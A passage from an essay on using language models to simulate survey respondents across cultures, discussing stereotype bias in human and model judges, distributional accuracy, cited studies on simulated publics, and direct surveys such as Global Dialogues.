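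On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views. An answer that covered only two of them, the most popular, held by 61% of participants, and one held by 5%, would score 2/6, or 0.33. Across all the questions, the eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. The same method would work in China, but researchers can't use an American sample to find out which Chinese views a model leaves out.

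A model can achieve distributional pluralism for a whole population while getting every group in it wrong. Suppose that 60% of students in Shanghai and 45% in Chicago would take a coin flip, and that a model swaps the two figures. If the population has equal numbers of students from each city, the model's overall prediction is still correct, at 52.5%.

Weighting each group correctly doesn't solve this. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticises an earlier method that combined models of different communities in proportion to their populations. The method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

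### Who judges whether an answer sounds right?

Developers often evaluate a persona by asking people, or another language model, whether its answers sound authentic. If the judges believe the stereotype, they will prefer a model that repeats it. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers:

1. A survey finds that 60% of investors in Shanghai would choose shares over savings.
2. Outsiders guess that only 30% would.
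3. The outsiders read one simulated answer at a time and say whether it sounds like an investor in Shanghai. They approve each answer as often as they expect to hear it, so they approve "shares" 30% of the time and "savings" 70% of the time.
4. A model that chooses shares 60% of the time, like the real investors, gets an approval rate of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 46%. A model that chooses shares only 30% of the time gets 58%.

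The table also includes two models that always give the same answer, and a second set of judges who know the real figure and approve "shares" 60% of the time.

| Model | Approved by outsiders | Approved by informed judges | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses shares 60% of the time | 46% | 52% | 0 points |
| Chooses shares 30% of the time | 58% | 46% | 30 points |
| Always chooses savings | 70% | 40% | 60 points |
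| Always chooses shares | 30% | 60% | 40 points |

The outsiders give their highest score to the least accurate model. Training a model on the outsiders' approval would push it towards choosing savings every time. Using another language model as the judge wouldn't help if that judge had learned the same stereotype.

Informed judges do better, but they still prefer the model that always chooses shares over the one that matches the survey. When judges rate one answer at a time, they favor the typical answer, even if they are right about what is typical. Only comparing the models with the survey ranks the accurate one first.

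People can also misjudge their own group. In Hsee and Weber's study, Chinese students predicted their compatriots' choices well, but American students thought other Americans were much bolder than they actually were. Asking people what they themselves would choose is safer than asking them to predict what others in their group would choose.

*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compared how a model and three people living in Singapore judged pairs of answers from simulated Singaporeans. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the people was 0.63 on which answer better matched a real survey response, but only 0.32 on which had the more authentic tone and reasoning. They had the survey response to check the match against, but had to judge authenticity by impression.

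Model judges can also overrate cultural relevance. In *DIWALI* (2025), a study of texts adapted for Indian readers, they gave higher scores than human evaluators did.

Human judges don't always reward stereotypes. Participants in *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) often took a stereotypical persona as a sign that AI had written it, and thought a person was more likely to have written an unconventional one. But they sometimes found a persona less believable when it lacked familiar traits. American judges might find an accurate portrait of a bold Chinese investor less believable for the same reason.

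Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace the human raters in their benchmark. Gemini predicted each person's rating of an answer from that person's written opinion and ratings of other answers. The researchers report a correlation of 0.88 between the eight models' rankings from human ratings and their rankings from Gemini's predictions. However, they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept them for the other seven.

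The ranking of all eight models by predicted score has a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The scores are close together, so some changes in rank are expected, but these results are a weak basis for letting a model decide whether people would feel represented.

### Consulting a simulated public

Policy researchers could use a silicon sample to estimate what the public wants, and AI companies could use one to decide how their models should behave. A stereotype in the simulated answers could then become a rule for how a model behaves. For example, if simulated Chinese users prefer cautious financial advice, a developer might train an assistant to give cautious advice to real Chinese users. If the developer then asks the model that simulated those users whether Chinese users like the advice, the answer will probably be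 yes.

*Beyond WEIRD* compared GPT-4's simulations of American, Saudi and Emirati opinion on policy with real people's answers. The two were reasonably similar on average in all three countries, though the correlations were weaker for Saudis and Emiratis. The simulated people tended to be more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones. A government that relied on them might overestimate support for women's employment or offer too little financial education.

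The tendency was weaker for Saudis and Emiratis than for Americans, and unequal errors can distort the gaps between the countries. The researchers compared the simulated answers only with measured ones, so we don't know whether people would make the same mistake.

In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (2026), Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked 193 people and five open-source models to rate 50 identity groups, such as Black women. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The models' agreement with people also varied substantially between groups, including groups defined by nationality.

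This study found that the models' ratings of groups were more biased than people's, but it didn't measure what the groups themselves are like, so it can't show whether either set of ratings was accurate. People may also have hidden some of their negative views from the researchers, in which case the models could be closer to what people privately think.

### When a model beats another person

Abdel Haq and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that simulation has advantages. They gave Americans pairs of fictional life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In one story, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries. The stories differed in income, length of life, working conditions and much else. GPT-5.4, in the role of an adult American, made the same choices before the researchers had published any results it could have learned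 from.

Two people who read the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first, so its choice predicted a person's preference better than another person's choice did.

This is partly because people's choices are noisy and their preferences differ. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 71% of people choose the more popular life in a typical pair. Two random people would then agree 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), while someone who always picked the more popular life would agree with 71% of people. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the more popular life 86–92% of the time, though these estimates are imprecise.

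GPT-5.4 was less useful for telling Americans apart. Adding a person's age, sex, family situation and attitudes to the prompt didn't noticeably improve its predictions. People's earlier choices were also a better guide than the model. When they saw a pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life 74% of the time. The study shows that a model can learn what most Americans want, but it doesn't show that a model can answer as a particular kind of American or as someone from China.

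Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that models can predict a group's average opinion better than human annotators can, even annotators who belong to the group. One reason is that a model's estimates vary less. Suppose a single member's guess is typically off by 20 points, with no bias in either direction, while a model is always 10 points too low. The model is more accurate than that one person. But if 25 members guess independently, their average is typically off by only 4 points, so even a small survey of members can be more accurate than the model.

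Simulations are often judged successful by a modest standard. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers, and 35 of them checked only the average answer to each question. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models could reproduce the direction of an effect on how people judged news headlines, but not reliably its size or how much it varied between groups.

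These limits matter less for a pilot study. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest using models to screen questions and estimate likely effects before paying for a large survey. If a simulated Chinese respondent is too cautious in the pilot, the later survey of real people can correct the mistake, unless the pilot result led the researcher to drop the question.

Their suggestion to study people whom researchers can't survey, such as communities without internet access, is riskier. Outsiders may have written much of the text about these communities, and researchers may have no measured answers they could use to detect a stereotype.

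### Asking people directly

The alternative is to ask the people concerned about their values. Through its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project is asking thousands of people in over 70 countries what they want from AI, and anyone can use the data, according to its *Global Dialogues Challenge*. The organisation's *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs have used the results, and announces plans to follow the same people over time from 2026.

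If 7,000 people were divided equally among 70 countries, each country would have 100, and an estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Samples of that size are large enough to detect a large mistake about a country, but not to measure a small difference between countries.

OpenAI has also consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, an average of about 53 per country, and adopted some of the changes their answers suggested. Participants had to be able to read English, so those in countries such as China or Egypt probably weren't typical of the population.

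Such surveys can contain sampling errors and misleading translations, but they at least record participants' own answers. They could also show whether models share people's mistakes about other countries. Organisers would only have to add a few questions asking participants to guess how people in another country had answered, then ask a model the same questions.
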